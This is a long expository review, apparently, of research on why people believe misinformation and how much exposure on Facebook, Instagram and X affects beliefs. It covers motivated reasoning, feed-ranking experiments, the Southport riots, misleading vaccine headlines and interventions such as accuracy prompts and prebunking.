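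Counting how many false headlines people believe can't settle the matter. Imagine three readers who each accept 40% of the false headlines they see:

- Ana accepts 50% of true headlines, so she can barely tell the two kinds apart.
- Ben accepts 90% of true headlines. He tells them apart well but is quick to say yes.
- Cara accepts 70% of the false headlines that favour her party and 10% of those that favour the other one.

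Discernment is the difference between how much people believe true claims and how much they believe false ones. Ana needs more discernment, Ben needs a higher standard of proof, and Cara needs to apply the same standard to both parties.

The case for inattention rests largely on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In many countries, people who do well on it are better at telling real news from fake. Sultan and colleagues found that this held for both Democrats and Republicans. This counts against the idea that people mainly use their intelligence to defend their own side, since good reasoners would then be expected to believe convenient falsehoods more readily. People also often do quite well when an experimenter asks whether a headline is true, which suggests that those who fall for false stories elsewhere may not be using the skills they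 have.

Those who favour motivated reasoning as an explanation point out that people make Cara's mistake all the time. In the data that Sultan and colleagues pooled, participants were more likely to call a headline true if it suited their party, whether or not it was true, while their ability to tell true from false hardly changed. This bias was somewhat stronger among people who scored well on the reflection test, as one would expect if they were using their skill to justify what they wanted to believe. But the difference was small, studies with large, representative samples have failed to find it, and Sultan and colleagues recommend caution about it. They add that headlines which suit a person's party may be more familiar, in which case the illusory truth effect would explain some of the apparent party bias.

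In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) ran two studies, one about politics and one about COVID-19 vaccines, and measured all three kinds of error in each participant. Each kind helped predict who believed false statements. Reflective, open-minded people were better at telling true from false in both studies, but they were not reliably less biased towards their own side.

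They also tested explanations of that bias. If people distort evidence to protect their self-image, those with high self-esteem should need to do it less. If the bias comes from firm prior beliefs, people who readily admit they could be wrong should show less of it. Neither prediction held up across the two studies, and none of the 15 traits they measured reliably predicted partisan bias. The links between traits and bias may have been too weak to detect, so the results don't refute either theory. They do suggest that inattention and partisanship cause different errors, and that getting people to think harder would help Ana more than Cara.

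### Gullible or too suspicious

The psychologist Hugo Mercier rejects the idea that readers are gullible. In *Not Born Yesterday*, he argues that humans evolved to be careful about what others tell them, because a species that believed everything it heard would be easy to exploit. He and his colleagues call this capacity epistemic vigilance. As Williams summarises the view, people by default reject a claim that conflicts with what they believe, unless someone gives them a good argument or they have reason to trust the source. The interviewer at Hear This Idea suggests imagining trying to persuade a friend in a pub of some wild story from the internet. Most people would find this very hard, and it is odd to assume that strangers are much more gullible than one's friends.

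Research on ordinary conversation seems to show the opposite, a "truth bias" in which people tend to accept what others tell them. This tendency is sensible if most of what they hear is true. News may be different, since many people distrust journalists and expect to find rubbish on social media.

Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis is the broadest test of this. It combines 67 publications in which 194,438 people rated the accuracy of true and false news. People rated true news as more accurate by a wide margin (d = 1.12, in the same kind of unit as g). A true story would get a higher rating than a false one about 79% of the time, by the bell-curve calculation used above. True news was rated as more accurate in 298 of 303 comparisons.

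People also erred slightly towards doubt (d = 0.32). On a scale from 0 for false to 1 for true, they rated true news about 0.60 on average, which was 0.40 too low, and false news about 0.36, which was 0.36 too high. Pfänder and Altay found no clear difference in doubt between political news, news about COVID-19 and news on other subjects. But in the experiments that compared political news from both sides, participants were clearly too suspicious of news that favoured the other side, while there was no clear sign that they were too trusting of news that favoured their own.

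One important limit of these results is that nearly all the false stories came from fact-checking sites, which tend to cover claims that somebody already finds suspicious. Three papers instead had people judge news outlets' headlines soon after they were published. The 10,170 participants, all in the United States, were worse at telling true from false and tended to believe too much. The false name in Southport was a similarly new claim in the hours when it spread fastest.

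The other limit is that the experimenters asked people to judge whether the stories were accurate. Being asked alerts participants that some may be false, and prompts them to think about accuracy when they might otherwise have scrolled past. Pfänder and Altay suggest that people browsing social media may be less discerning than their participants, and perhaps less sceptical too.

Sultan and colleagues found no overall tendency to doubt headlines in their American data, where people were right about 68.5% of true headlines and 67.2% of false ones. Differences in answer scales may explain part of the disagreement between studies, since Pfänder and Altay found less doubt in studies that asked for a yes or no. But some individual experiments leaned towards doubt and others towards belief, so the choice of headlines probably matters too.

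Even without a bias towards doubt, rejecting true news may be the more common mistake. If 50 of the 1,000 stories a person sees are false, and the person judges them as accurately as Sultan and colleagues' participants did, they will believe about 16 false stories and reject about 299 true ones. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more to gain from helping people accept reliable news than from making them warier. This seems right if every mistake counts equally, but believing one false story about a murderer can do more harm than disbelieving 299 reports about interest rates.

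Vigilance also depends on the beliefs people already have. A reader who thinks asylum seekers are dangerous and that the police hide this will find the Southport rumour plausible and the police denial suspicious, so being vigilant helps keep the reader's mistaken beliefs in place. The experiments by Jones and colleagues also give reason to doubt that people watch their sources as carefully as Mercier believes, since participants who received no feedback kept trusting an adviser who had been wrong every time.

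### Who is more easily misled

Sultan and colleagues' data cover 256,337 judgements by 11,561 Americans. Older people and those who scored higher on the reflection test were better at telling true headlines from false. Democrats did better than Republicans, while men and women did about equally well.

Education made no clear difference. The estimated benefit was slightly above zero, but the uncertainty range reached down to zero, so a small benefit is still possible. More educated people were also a little more inclined to call any headline true. This is surprising, because schools and universities claim to teach critical thinking. A degree may give people knowledge of a subject without teaching them to judge headlines outside it.

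The result for age is odd too. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Educated but easily fooled?* points out that older people share more misinformation online even though they are better at recognising it. Older people who take part in online experiments may be unusually good with computers. Or people may consider things other than accuracy when deciding what to share.

The party difference also needs careful interpretation. Sultan and colleagues cite evidence that false news in the United States tends to favour conservative positions and true news liberal ones. Republicans therefore face more falsehoods that suit them, and the experiments can't show how Democrats would do if the pattern were reversed.

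Belief was most strongly associated with familiarity. People were much more likely to believe a headline if they said they had seen it before. The institute treats this as a warning about repeated exposure, but only six of the experiments measured familiarity, and they relied on people's own reports, so some participants may have thought a headline was familiar because it sounded true. The experiments that control what people see beforehand are better evidence about repetition, and they show a smaller effect.

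*Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia*, a review from November 2026, found no demographic group that was consistently more susceptible. Education mattered in some of the studies it covers, depending on the claim and the country.

### Beliefs in search of a reason

Williams (2022) argues in *The marketplace of rationalizations* that in politics, readers often go looking for claims rather than just coming across them.

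Williams begins by observing that people want to believe some things for reasons unrelated to evidence. People enjoy thinking that their own group is good and its rivals are wicked, and saying so wins them friends within the group. A mistaken belief about a distant political event also does almost no harm to the person who holds it. But nobody can simply decide to believe something. Nobody could sincerely believe that the moon is made of cheese, however much they were paid. People need something that looks like a good reason, and Williams calls information that provides one a rationalisation.

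When many people want to believe the same thing, commentators, partisan outlets and influencers can specialise in producing justifications for it, so people don't each have to invent their own. Audiences reward these producers with subscriptions, attention and status. The producers compete, so the justifications get better, at least in the eyes of those who want them.

The product is more often a selection of true facts than a plain lie, because a justification is useless to someone who can see that it is false. Newspapers with mainly Democratic readers, for example, give more coverage to Republican scandals, and those with mainly Republican readers give more to Democratic ones. The propagandist in the tobacco model also selected true results, but he did it to deceive people who wanted the right answer, whereas Williams's producers have customers who would be disappointed by a balanced account.

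On Williams's account, a person who already has a loyalty or a grievance looks for something that justifies it, finds the false claim and becomes surer. The usual account instead starts with the false claim, which the person comes across, believes and then acts badly on. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 people who saw a false story about migrants now think that migrants are dangerous, but 270 of them already thought so. The story converted at most 30 people, so counting all 300 as converts would overestimate its effect on belief at least tenfold.

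Removing one false claim may therefore achieve little, because people who want a justification will look for another. This could be why the belief that the Southport attacker was a Muslim spread after the police denial, though the news about the al-Qaeda manual may also explain it.

Williams describes his article as speculative, but he offers evidence. Partisans will pay to avoid hearing the other side's arguments, which makes little sense if they only want the truth. Republican voters largely accepted their party's changed positions on trade and foreign policy under Donald Trump, while right-wing media kept supplying reasons to fear the Democrats. Williams infers that these voters wanted to justify their hostility to the Democrats but merely happened to hold their policy views. When fact-checkers convince partisans that a claim favouring their party is false, they accept the correction but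 support the party as much as before.

Each of these findings has other possible explanations. Someone who thinks a newspaper is unreliable has a good reason not to read it, and a voter may support a party for many reasons besides a claim that turned out to be false. The theory is most convincing for committed partisans and least convincing for people who have no stake in a particular answer. A parent searching for information about a new vaccine, for example, may simply want to know whether it is safe.

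Misinformation can still do harm under this theory. Williams accepts that a steady supply of justifications can entrench and radicalise people, and that some of it reaches people who weren't looking for it. He grants that false news played a role in the British riots of 2024. A man who already disliked migrants did not need the false name to form his opinion, but it may have given him a reason to join a riot that evening.

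### Believing, sharing and clicking

People sometimes share a story they don't believe because it would matter if it were true, rather than to mock it. In an experiment reported in *Are we willing to share what we believe is true?*, participants rated news that differed in truth, style and fit with their attitudes. All three affected whether they believed it, but truth mattered most.

A style that attracts attention can make a post less convincing. Vijaykumar (2026), in *The clickbait paradox*, showed 203 adults mock social media posts, some true and some false, written either plainly or as clickbait, a sensational style meant to make people click. Participants found the clickbait posts less credible and said they were less likely to engage with them. Clickbait lowered the credibility of true posts more than that of false ones. False posts drew less engagement than true ones overall, but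 people were no less willing to share them. The people who knew least about how news media work were more likely to find clickbait credible.

The participants were reporting what they would do, and their real behaviour may differ. *Analyzing Sensationalism in News on Twitter X*, a study of 25,600 tweets by news organisations, found that tweets with more sensational features received more likes. Both results could be right, because very few people react to any given post. If 3% of readers click "like" on a sensational version and 2% do so on a plain one, the sensational version gets 50% more likes, even if most of the other 97% think less of it.

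A feed that ranks posts by engagement may reward honest publishers for sensational headlines, but those headlines also make their accurate stories harder to believe. This hurts them more than it hurts publishers of false stories, who have less credibility to lose.

### How sceptics can still be moved

The illusory truth effect is compatible with general scepticism, because scepticism concerns how believable people find a claim, while the illusory truth effect concerns how much more believable it becomes when they see it again. Bowes and Fazio's participants found repeated conspiracy claims more believable than new ones but still thought, on average, that the repeated claims were false. Similarly, *You won't believe it!* reports that people generally give clickbait headlines little credence but believe them somewhat more if they have seen them before.

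The two findings also come largely from different conditions. Participants in the headline experiments judge whether claims are true, and making that judgement when they first see a claim nearly removes the effect of repetition. Nobody asks people scrolling through a feed to do this, so they may be less sceptical and more affected by repetition than participants in these experiments.

A small shift in belief can matter when the audience is large, even if most people remain sceptical. Suppose belief in a false headline follows a bell curve, and the average reader is one standard deviation short of accepting it. About 16% of readers accept it anyway. If seeing it again moves everyone by 0.17 standard deviations, the average effect in headline studies, the share rises to about 20%. Most readers still reject the headline, but an audience of a million would include about 45,000 new believers.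 A true headline would gain in much the same way, so the effect of repetition on a group depends on which claims its members keep seeing.

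## What exposure to false claims has been shown to do

A tiny shift in belief can add up across a large audience, but only if that audience sees the claim. Whether misinformation has a large overall effect therefore depends on how much of it people see and how it affects them. For the United States, researchers now have good figures on exposure and several large experiments on its effects.

### How much people see

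View counts make misinformation look more common than it is. The press widely repeated that Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, point out that the trolls' posts made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Other figures in their review are higher, mostly because they are shares of a smaller total. Untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the same election. A study that also counted television found that fake news sites made up 0.1% of the American media diet. Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

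Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, had better data than anyone before them, covering every active adult user of the two platforms in the United States. They counted views of content from untrustworthy Pages, groups, websites and accounts. Such content made up 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw and 0.1% on Instagram, according to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), a trade-press account of the findings. (Half of users saw a larger share than the median user, and half a smaller one.)

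The median doesn't show how unevenly people saw this material. On Facebook, 23% of users accounted for about 80% of the views, so the average user in that group saw roughly 13 times as much as the average user outside it. Among the most exposed 2.5%, at least 14% of everything they saw came from untrustworthy sources. Most views were of content from sources that people had chosen to follow, which is evidence against the idea that Facebook mainly pushed misinformation on unwilling readers.

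Budak and colleagues describe the audience for false and inflammatory content as a "narrow fringe". That fits Twitter in 2016, where 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. It fits Facebook in 2020 less well, since the audience there included 23% of American users, or 53 million accounts.

All these figures depend on somebody having identified the untrustworthy sources. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, explains in an article for UTS that a source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had twice found it publishing false content. Those partners published roughly 300 American fact-checks in January 2020. Software then matched such verdicts to other posts and labelled about 180 million pieces of content over the year, but a source whose falsehoods nobody had checked still counted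 as trustworthy. The method also counts the many true stories that untrustworthy sources publish, which is an error in the other direction, and nobody knows which error is larger.

### Taking the worst sources out of the feed

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also tested what happens when people see less of this material. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of their nearly 16,000 volunteers. This had no measurable effect on any of the ten outcomes they compared for each platform, which included belief in false claims, discernment, polarisation and trust in the media. They found no effect even among people who had seen the most misinformation beforehand, though Rizoiu notes that the estimates for that group are less precise.

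The published figures for the size of the cut seem to disagree. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues put it at approximately 70% on both platforms, but the daily counts that AdNews reports imply a cut of about 54% on each. Facebook users went from 5.6 views of untrustworthy content a day to 2.6, and Instagram users went from 22.9 to 10.6. The 70% probably covers only what people saw in their feeds, while the daily counts also include what they saw elsewhere, such as on a Page they opened directly. If the experiment left those other views unchanged, the Facebook figures are consistent. A 70% cut that removes 3.0 views a day implies 4.3 feed views to begin with, which leaves 1.3 from outside the feed. On this reading, people in the treated group still saw almost half as much from untrustworthy sources as everyone else.

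The change was also small relative to the whole feed. According to Rizoiu, Facebook users lost about three of the 250 posts they viewed each day, and Instagram users about 12 of 1,050. Researchers can ask about only a handful of false claims in a survey, and many of the missing posts presumably didn't concern those claims.

A fair objection is that the experiment reduced exposure only slightly, because there was little misinformation to remove. It is good evidence that three months of ordinary exposure to known bad sources did little to the average volunteer's beliefs. But an effect confined to a few posts would be very hard to detect in an average over thousands of people, so the experiment is poor evidence about how a single false post affects someone who reads it.

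### Facebook in order of posting

This experiment belongs to a series that Meta and outside academics ran together during the 2020 election. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the earlier ones. In the best known, published in 2023, researchers randomly gave some users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and on Facebook they saw about half as much uncivil content. But the share of their Facebook feed that came from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. The researchers detected no difference in polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

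Two companion experiments also left people's attitudes unchanged. One removed reshared posts from participants' feeds, and the other cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Participants who lost reshared posts knew less about the news, probably because their friends had been sharing reliable stories as well as dubious ones.

The rise in untrustworthy content means that Facebook's algorithm was showing people less of it than a chronological feed would have, which counts against blaming ranking for misinformation. Critics reply that the algorithm was not behaving normally. From about early November 2020, Meta introduced 63 emergency measures to reduce the flow of falsehoods to all users. Rizoiu cites an estimate, from a re-analysis of one of the companion studies, that these measures cut the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24%.

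This is a serious criticism, but it probably doesn't reverse the result. Without a 24% cut, the ranked feed would have contained about 1.32 times as much untrustworthy content as it did (1 / 0.76). The chronological feed contained at least 1.67 times as much, so it would still have had about 27% more than the ranked feed. This calculation favors the critics, because it assumes that the measures were in force for the whole experiment and had no effect on the chronological feed. The criticism weakens the finding about attitudes more. If Meta had already removed some of the worst material from everyone's feed, the comparison can't show how Facebook's usual ranking affects people's beliefs.

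Meta's role is another reason for caution. Michael Wagner, an academic whom the project appointed as its observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment without the platform's help. In the summer of 2023, they paid American X users to use either the ranked "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers assigned the feeds at random within both groups, so they could measure the effects of starting and stopping use of the algorithm separately.

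| Share of participants | Stayed on chronological | Moved to ranked | Stayed on ranked | Moved to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

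People who moved to the ranked feed became more conservative on all three political questions. Across questions about policy and current events, they shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. People who moved off it hardly changed. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not measurably change in either group.

The table suggests an explanation. After seven weeks, the people who had moved to the ranked feed gave much the same answers as those who had used it all along, as though they had caught up. Gauthier and colleagues think this happened because of what the algorithm showed people and whom they then followed. X's algorithm showed people more posts by political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations, and it favoured conservative posts more than liberal ones. Some people who saw conservative activists' posts this way began to follow them. A chronological feed consists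 of posts from the accounts a person follows, so somebody who later switches the algorithm off keeps seeing those activists. The chronological feeds of people the researchers had moved to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never moved.

The explanation may be incomplete, because Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out that users who had chosen the chronological feed were easier to influence than the rest. The half of the experiment that found effects included only about 1,200 people, and those effects came mostly from Republicans and independents. The experiment also tested X at only one time, under one owner.

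These are changes of opinion, and the study does not show that anyone's beliefs became less accurate. Whether inflation matters more than health care has no correct answer, and a low opinion of Zelensky is not a factual error. Some of the questions about Trump are closer to factual, such as whether the investigations were an attempt to stop his campaign, but Gauthier and colleagues recorded only whether people agreed. The study supports the premise that what people read influences their opinions. It bears on accuracy only indirectly, by showing that a ranked feed can push many people in the same direction at once. Shared influence of this kind stops individual errors from cancelling out.

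It also changes how to interpret the experiments at Meta, which all took something away from people who had used the platform for years. If the algorithm's main effects come early and then persist, removing it later would show no effect even if it had mattered a great deal.

### Using social media more, and giving it up

Few studies have measured accuracy directly. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) followed two panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the COVID-19 pandemic. Before each survey, they picked news stories that were getting a lot of engagement on social media, some with a true central claim and some with a false one, and asked participants to judge those claims. They also had tracking data on the apps and websites used by 624 people in the election panel and 1,010 in the pandemic panel.

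Li and colleagues scored discernment on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was around 0.75, and it didn't fall significantly with heavier use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram. People who reported using YouTube more did slightly better, as did those in the pandemic panel who reported using Twitter more, but both associations disappeared when they used the tracking data instead of self-reports. They controlled for stable differences between people, so the result doesn't simply reflect such differences between heavy and light users.

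The study's weakness is that it measured only time spent on social media, so an hour of cooking videos counts the same as an hour of vaccine conspiracies. If a few people use social media mainly to find false stories and most use it for other things, the average could stay flat while those few get steadily worse. Li and colleagues accept this and say that their results rule out only large, widespread effects.

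Experiments in which people give up a platform come closer to testing cause and effect. Li and colleagues describe two. In 2018, people left Facebook for a month, and their knowledge of political news became less accurate. In a much larger experiment in 2020, people left for the six weeks before the election. They knew less about current events than those who stayed, but were better at telling true claims from false ones and believed three particular false claims a little less.

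The 2020 result is the most direct experimental evidence that using Facebook makes people's beliefs less accurate, though the effect is modest. It is also evidence that Facebook informs people about real events. Whether a group benefits when its members know of fewer real events but also believe fewer false claims depends on which questions it has to answer.

### Hiding the politicians

Budak and colleagues argue that the false claims that reach broad audiences through the mainstream media often originate with political leaders. If leaders also spread falsehoods on social media, hiding their posts there should make people more accurate. Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Elite Effect* with an app that showed participants their own X timelines during the 2024 US election campaign. The app hid posts by political leaders for one group, and for another it also hid posts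 that mentioned them. Both groups saw less material from unreliable sources. The researchers report that both also became less susceptible to misinformation, by 0.42 standard deviations on a list of political claims and by about 0.67 on headlines with pictures.

Those would be remarkable effects for a few weeks of a slightly altered feed, and there are strong reasons to doubt them. The *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect* show that Jaidka and colleagues recruited the comparison group in one phase and the two treated groups in a later one. Participants were therefore not randomly assigned to have leaders hidden or not, and the groups took part at different points in an eventful campaign. Before the experiment started, the comparison group averaged 2.54 on the headlines with pictures, while the treated groups averaged 3.06 and 3.03, a gap about as large as the effect that Jaidka and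 colleagues later reported. About half of the participants dropped out.

The direction of the effect isn't clear either. According to the supplement, a higher score on the picture test means better accuracy, yet Jaidka and colleagues present a fall in the score as an improvement. They may have reversed the scale without saying so. The experiment is weak evidence about leaders until somebody repeats it with properly randomised groups.

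### A true story with fifty million readers

Most of these studies looked for harm in false claims or in sources known for them. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand looked more broadly at what Facebook users saw about COVID-19 vaccines in early 2021, and found that other content caused most of the harm. CIDRAP's *Study*, a report from an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, describes their method. They defined a story's impact as the number of people who see it multiplied by how much it influences each of them. To estimate that influence, they showed 130 headlines to thousands of people and asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. They used the answers to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated on Facebook between January and March.

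Headlines with false claims lowered people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19 by 1.5 percentage points. But links that fact-checkers had flagged received only 8.7 million views, about 0.04 for each of Facebook's 233 million American users, so Allen and colleagues estimated that they lowered intentions by just 0.05 points per user. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccines were individually less persuasive, as MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) notes, but people viewed them hundreds of millions of times. Allen and colleagues estimated that these stories lowered intentions by 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much as the flagged links.

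One *Chicago Tribune* story reached more than 50 million people on Facebook. Its headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", which was true, but it left out how often such a death would happen by chance. Suppose one healthy adult in 100,000 dies unexpectedly in any given fortnight. If 50 million healthy adults are injected with salt water, about 500 will die within two weeks. A reader who hears about one such death and none of the uneventful injections is in the same position as the policy maker who receives only the results that favour one side, though here there may be no propagandist.

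Allen and colleagues estimated the effect on intentions and didn't observe whether anyone went unvaccinated. Their estimate also assumes that a headline has the same effect in a feed as in a survey, and that the effects of many headlines add up, so the 2.28 points could be far too high. The comparison between the two kinds of story is more reliable, because most of the difference comes from the view counts, which they did not have to predict.

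### Whether the harm is overstated

Watts also co-wrote Budak and colleagues' article, the best-known statement of the sceptical view, so the two sides are closer than they may appear. The sceptics accept that misinformation can do harm, but they think commentators exaggerate how much of it people see, blame algorithms for what audiences want, and treat correlations as causes. Their case is stronger against some premises than others.

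They argue that demand affects reach more than ranking does. In one study, only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to videos from extremist channels, and many of the people who watched those channels had subscribed to them or arrived from other sites. When the far-right network Parler went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, its users found fringe content elsewhere and didn't consume less of it overall. This fits Williams's theory that people look for justifications of what they already want to believe. Gauthier and colleagues offer the best reply. If ranking influences whom people follow, then a view of a followed account's post may still result from ranking, and researchers who classify it as demand will underestimate amplification. But this hardly explains why Parler's users sought out fringe content on other sites.

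The sceptics say less about whether true claims persuade better than false ones. Budak and colleagues observe that competing messages weaken persuasion and that its effects tend to fade quickly. Both points are reasonable, but they also apply to accurate messages, so neither gives true claims an advantage.

The new experiments support the sceptics most strongly on whether what readers see influences them. Removing untrustworthy sources, reshared posts or like-minded friends did not measurably change what people believed. The evidence against the sceptics includes the 2020 experiment in which people left Facebook, the shift in opinion on X, and laboratory studies in which repeating a headline once makes it slightly more believable. These results are compatible if a false post typically has a small effect on its reader and most people read very few such posts.

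Sceptics argue that false claims have a negligible total effect because each exposure has a small effect and exposure is rare. Allen and colleagues' figures support this for flagged falsehoods about vaccines, but the conclusion doesn't generalise, because the total becomes much larger when misleading but accurate stories are included. Budak and colleagues are right, though, that a bad trend which coincides with the growth of social media need not result from it. Journalists called France's yellow vest protests a creation of Facebook, but the French were holding street protests long before Facebook existed, and opposition to vaccines is as old as vaccines.

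Budak and colleagues also caution that their evidence comes mainly from the United States and Western Europe, a limit that people who cite them tend to forget. They expect people in other regions to see more misinformation. Most Facebook users live outside the United States, but content from outside the country received only 13% of the 3.2 million hours the company spent finding and dealing with false or misleading content in 2020. Budak and colleagues want platforms to be held accountable for exposure among the heavily exposed minority instead of the average user.

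### One clean feed

An experiment that removes a false claim from one person's feed can miss the claim's effects on that person through other people. Suppose a false rumour that the local bank is about to fail spreads through a town. Researchers remove it from Ruth's feed and leave everyone else's unchanged. Ruth still hears the rumour from her sister, the local paper reports that customers are worried, and she joins a queue outside the bank. The researchers find that Ruth and a neighbour whose feed they didn't touch believe and do much the same things, so they report that removing the rumour had no measurable effect. That is correct for Ruth's feed alone, but if they had removed the rumour from every feed in town, there might have been no queue.

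An experiment on individuals can understate how much feeds contribute to belief in a rumour across a town. As an invented example, suppose that seeing the rumour in one's own feed adds 2 percentage points to the chance of believing it, and that other people's talk adds 0.8 points for every 1% of the town that believes it. Belief then settles at 10%, because 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10. Removing the rumour from one resident's feed lowers that person's chance of believing it to 8%, while removing it from everyone's feed lowers belief to zero. The experiment would measure an effect of 2 points, although the feeds were responsible for all 10.

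*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes this argument against the experiments at Meta, and concludes that their null results may often reflect a bias towards finding nothing. Some evidence suggests that influence does pass between friends. In a Facebook experiment, a message encouraging people to vote also seemed to affect their close friends, though not their distant ones. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) warns that the original analysis did not properly separate the two kinds of effect. The bias could also run the other way. If friends usually talk one another out of rumours, cleaning one person's feed would exaggerate the effect of cleaning everyone's. Finding out would require randomising whole networks of friends or whole towns, which is expensive and needs a platform's agreement.

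The rumour reached Ruth through the newspaper as well as through friends, and the newspaper reached her neighbour too. Budak and colleagues stress that politicians and the mainstream press often spread viral falsehoods to far larger audiences than the original posts reached. They conclude that we should worry less about feeds and more about leaders. But if an editor covers a rumour because it is popular online, the feed is still partly the cause, and the experiment can't detect this effect because it is the same in both groups. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026), which is mainly about mental health, similarly lists the way large institutions adapt to social media among the effects that a trial on individuals can't detect. Such a trial would also miss the changes in what authors write, which Clementson emphasises.

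Three months is long enough to show the effect of removing false posts if their influence fades within weeks, as Budak and colleagues think it often does, but too short if the influence lies in habits, loyalties or a list of followed accounts that people have built up over ten years.

These experiments would miss rare behaviour even if misinformation were its only cause. If false claims drew one user in 50,000 into a riot, a country with 40 million users would have 800 rioters, enough for several nights of serious violence. A group of 8,000 volunteers would contain an average of 0.16 rioters, so usually none. Rioters may also be less likely to sign up for an academic study. The experiments therefore provide no evidence on whether false claims cause events like the one in Southport.

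Trust is even harder to study in this way, because people can lose it without seeing any misinformation. Northwestern University's *New research shows perceptions of online misinformation may undermine satisfaction with democracy* describes work by Erik Nisbet, Chloe Mortenson and Garrett on what people believe about misinformation, rather than how much they see. Those who think it is widespread and persuasive may be less satisfied with democracy as a result. Removing false claims from Ruth's feed would not prevent this, since she would still hear on the news that everyone else was being fooled. Budak and colleagues, like Harris, warn that exaggerating the problem could reduce trust further.

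## Training and prompting readers

Changing a feed requires the platform's cooperation, but anyone can try to prepare its readers. The four main ways to do this are each based on a different explanation of why people believe or share misinformation.

- Media literacy lessons teach general habits for judging sources, such as leaving a website to see what others say about it. They help if readers lack skills.
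- Prebunking warns people about manipulation techniques, such as frightening language, before they meet them. It borrows from vaccination the idea that a weakened dose of misinformation builds resistance to the real thing.
- Accuracy prompts remind people to consider whether a post is true. They help if readers could tell but aren't paying attention.
- User corrections are comments that dispute a post. They appear next to the claim, so readers need no training beforehand.

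*Combating misinformation*, a trial with 33,233 Americans, compared nine prominent interventions in the same setting and found that a wide variety improved discernment. But researchers running a survey can make people read a lesson and then ask them to judge headlines, which doesn't happen on a social media feed.

### Reminders to think about accuracy

The largest field test is of accuracy prompts. Lin and Pennycook (2024) ran two experiments with colleagues at Meta and several universities, reported in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*. The Facebook experiment involved 33 million users. Over three weeks, users in the treated group saw an average of 3.2 prompts in place of ordinary ads.

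Among people who had shared misinformation the week before, the first prompt reduced the chance of sharing any in the next hour by 2.6% in relative terms, or 0.057 percentage points. Facebook therefore had to prompt about 1,750 of these people to stop one from sharing misinformation in that hour. Over the full three weeks, the prompts had no detectable effect on misinformation sharing. They also did not measurably reduce the sharing of other posts, which will matter to platforms.

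On Twitter, active users who had recently shared low-quality content saw about three prompts a day for more than a week. Their chance of sharing such content fell by 3.7% to 6.3%. An earlier survey experiment in 16 countries had found a 9.4% reduction in people's willingness to share false claims. Prompts therefore seem to work in real feeds, though less well than in surveys and only while they continue. They also can't stop people from sharing a falsehood they would still believe after thinking about it.

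### Lessons, warnings and practice

Students judge websites better after learning to check them as professional fact-checkers do, but this takes hours or even months of training, according to *The Power of the Crowd* (Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues, 2025). A short list of media literacy tips takes far less time. In a 2020 study by Andrew Guess and colleagues, such a list widened the gap between belief in mainstream and false headlines by 26.5% in the United States and 17.5% among highly educated Indians. The benefit remained several weeks later but had shrunk.

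Prebunking seems to fade faster. A 30-second video about emotional manipulation had repeatedly helped people recognise the technique in surveys, although in one study the benefit disappeared within 48 hours. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) showed the video as an ad on X and found no meaningful change in what people posted. In their pilot study, 0.47% of the tweets with links in each group led to unreliable sources.

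This is weak evidence against prebunking, because few of the targeted people saw the video. Roozenbeek and colleagues estimate that about 7.5% did, though the number of ad impressions would allow for as much as a quarter. If 7.5% is right and the video cut bad sharing by 5% among those who saw it, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.4%. Roozenbeek and colleagues also found that measuring over different periods could produce significant effects, even opposite ones, so the one-hour result on Facebook calls for some caution too.

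A broader kind of warning did slightly better in a recent survey experiment, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) catalogued the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims and wrote a lesson about the most common ones and how they combine. They included a reminder that using such a strategy doesn't make a claim false. They then compared several groups of Americans, 749 people in total, who rated true and false claims on a seven-point scale.

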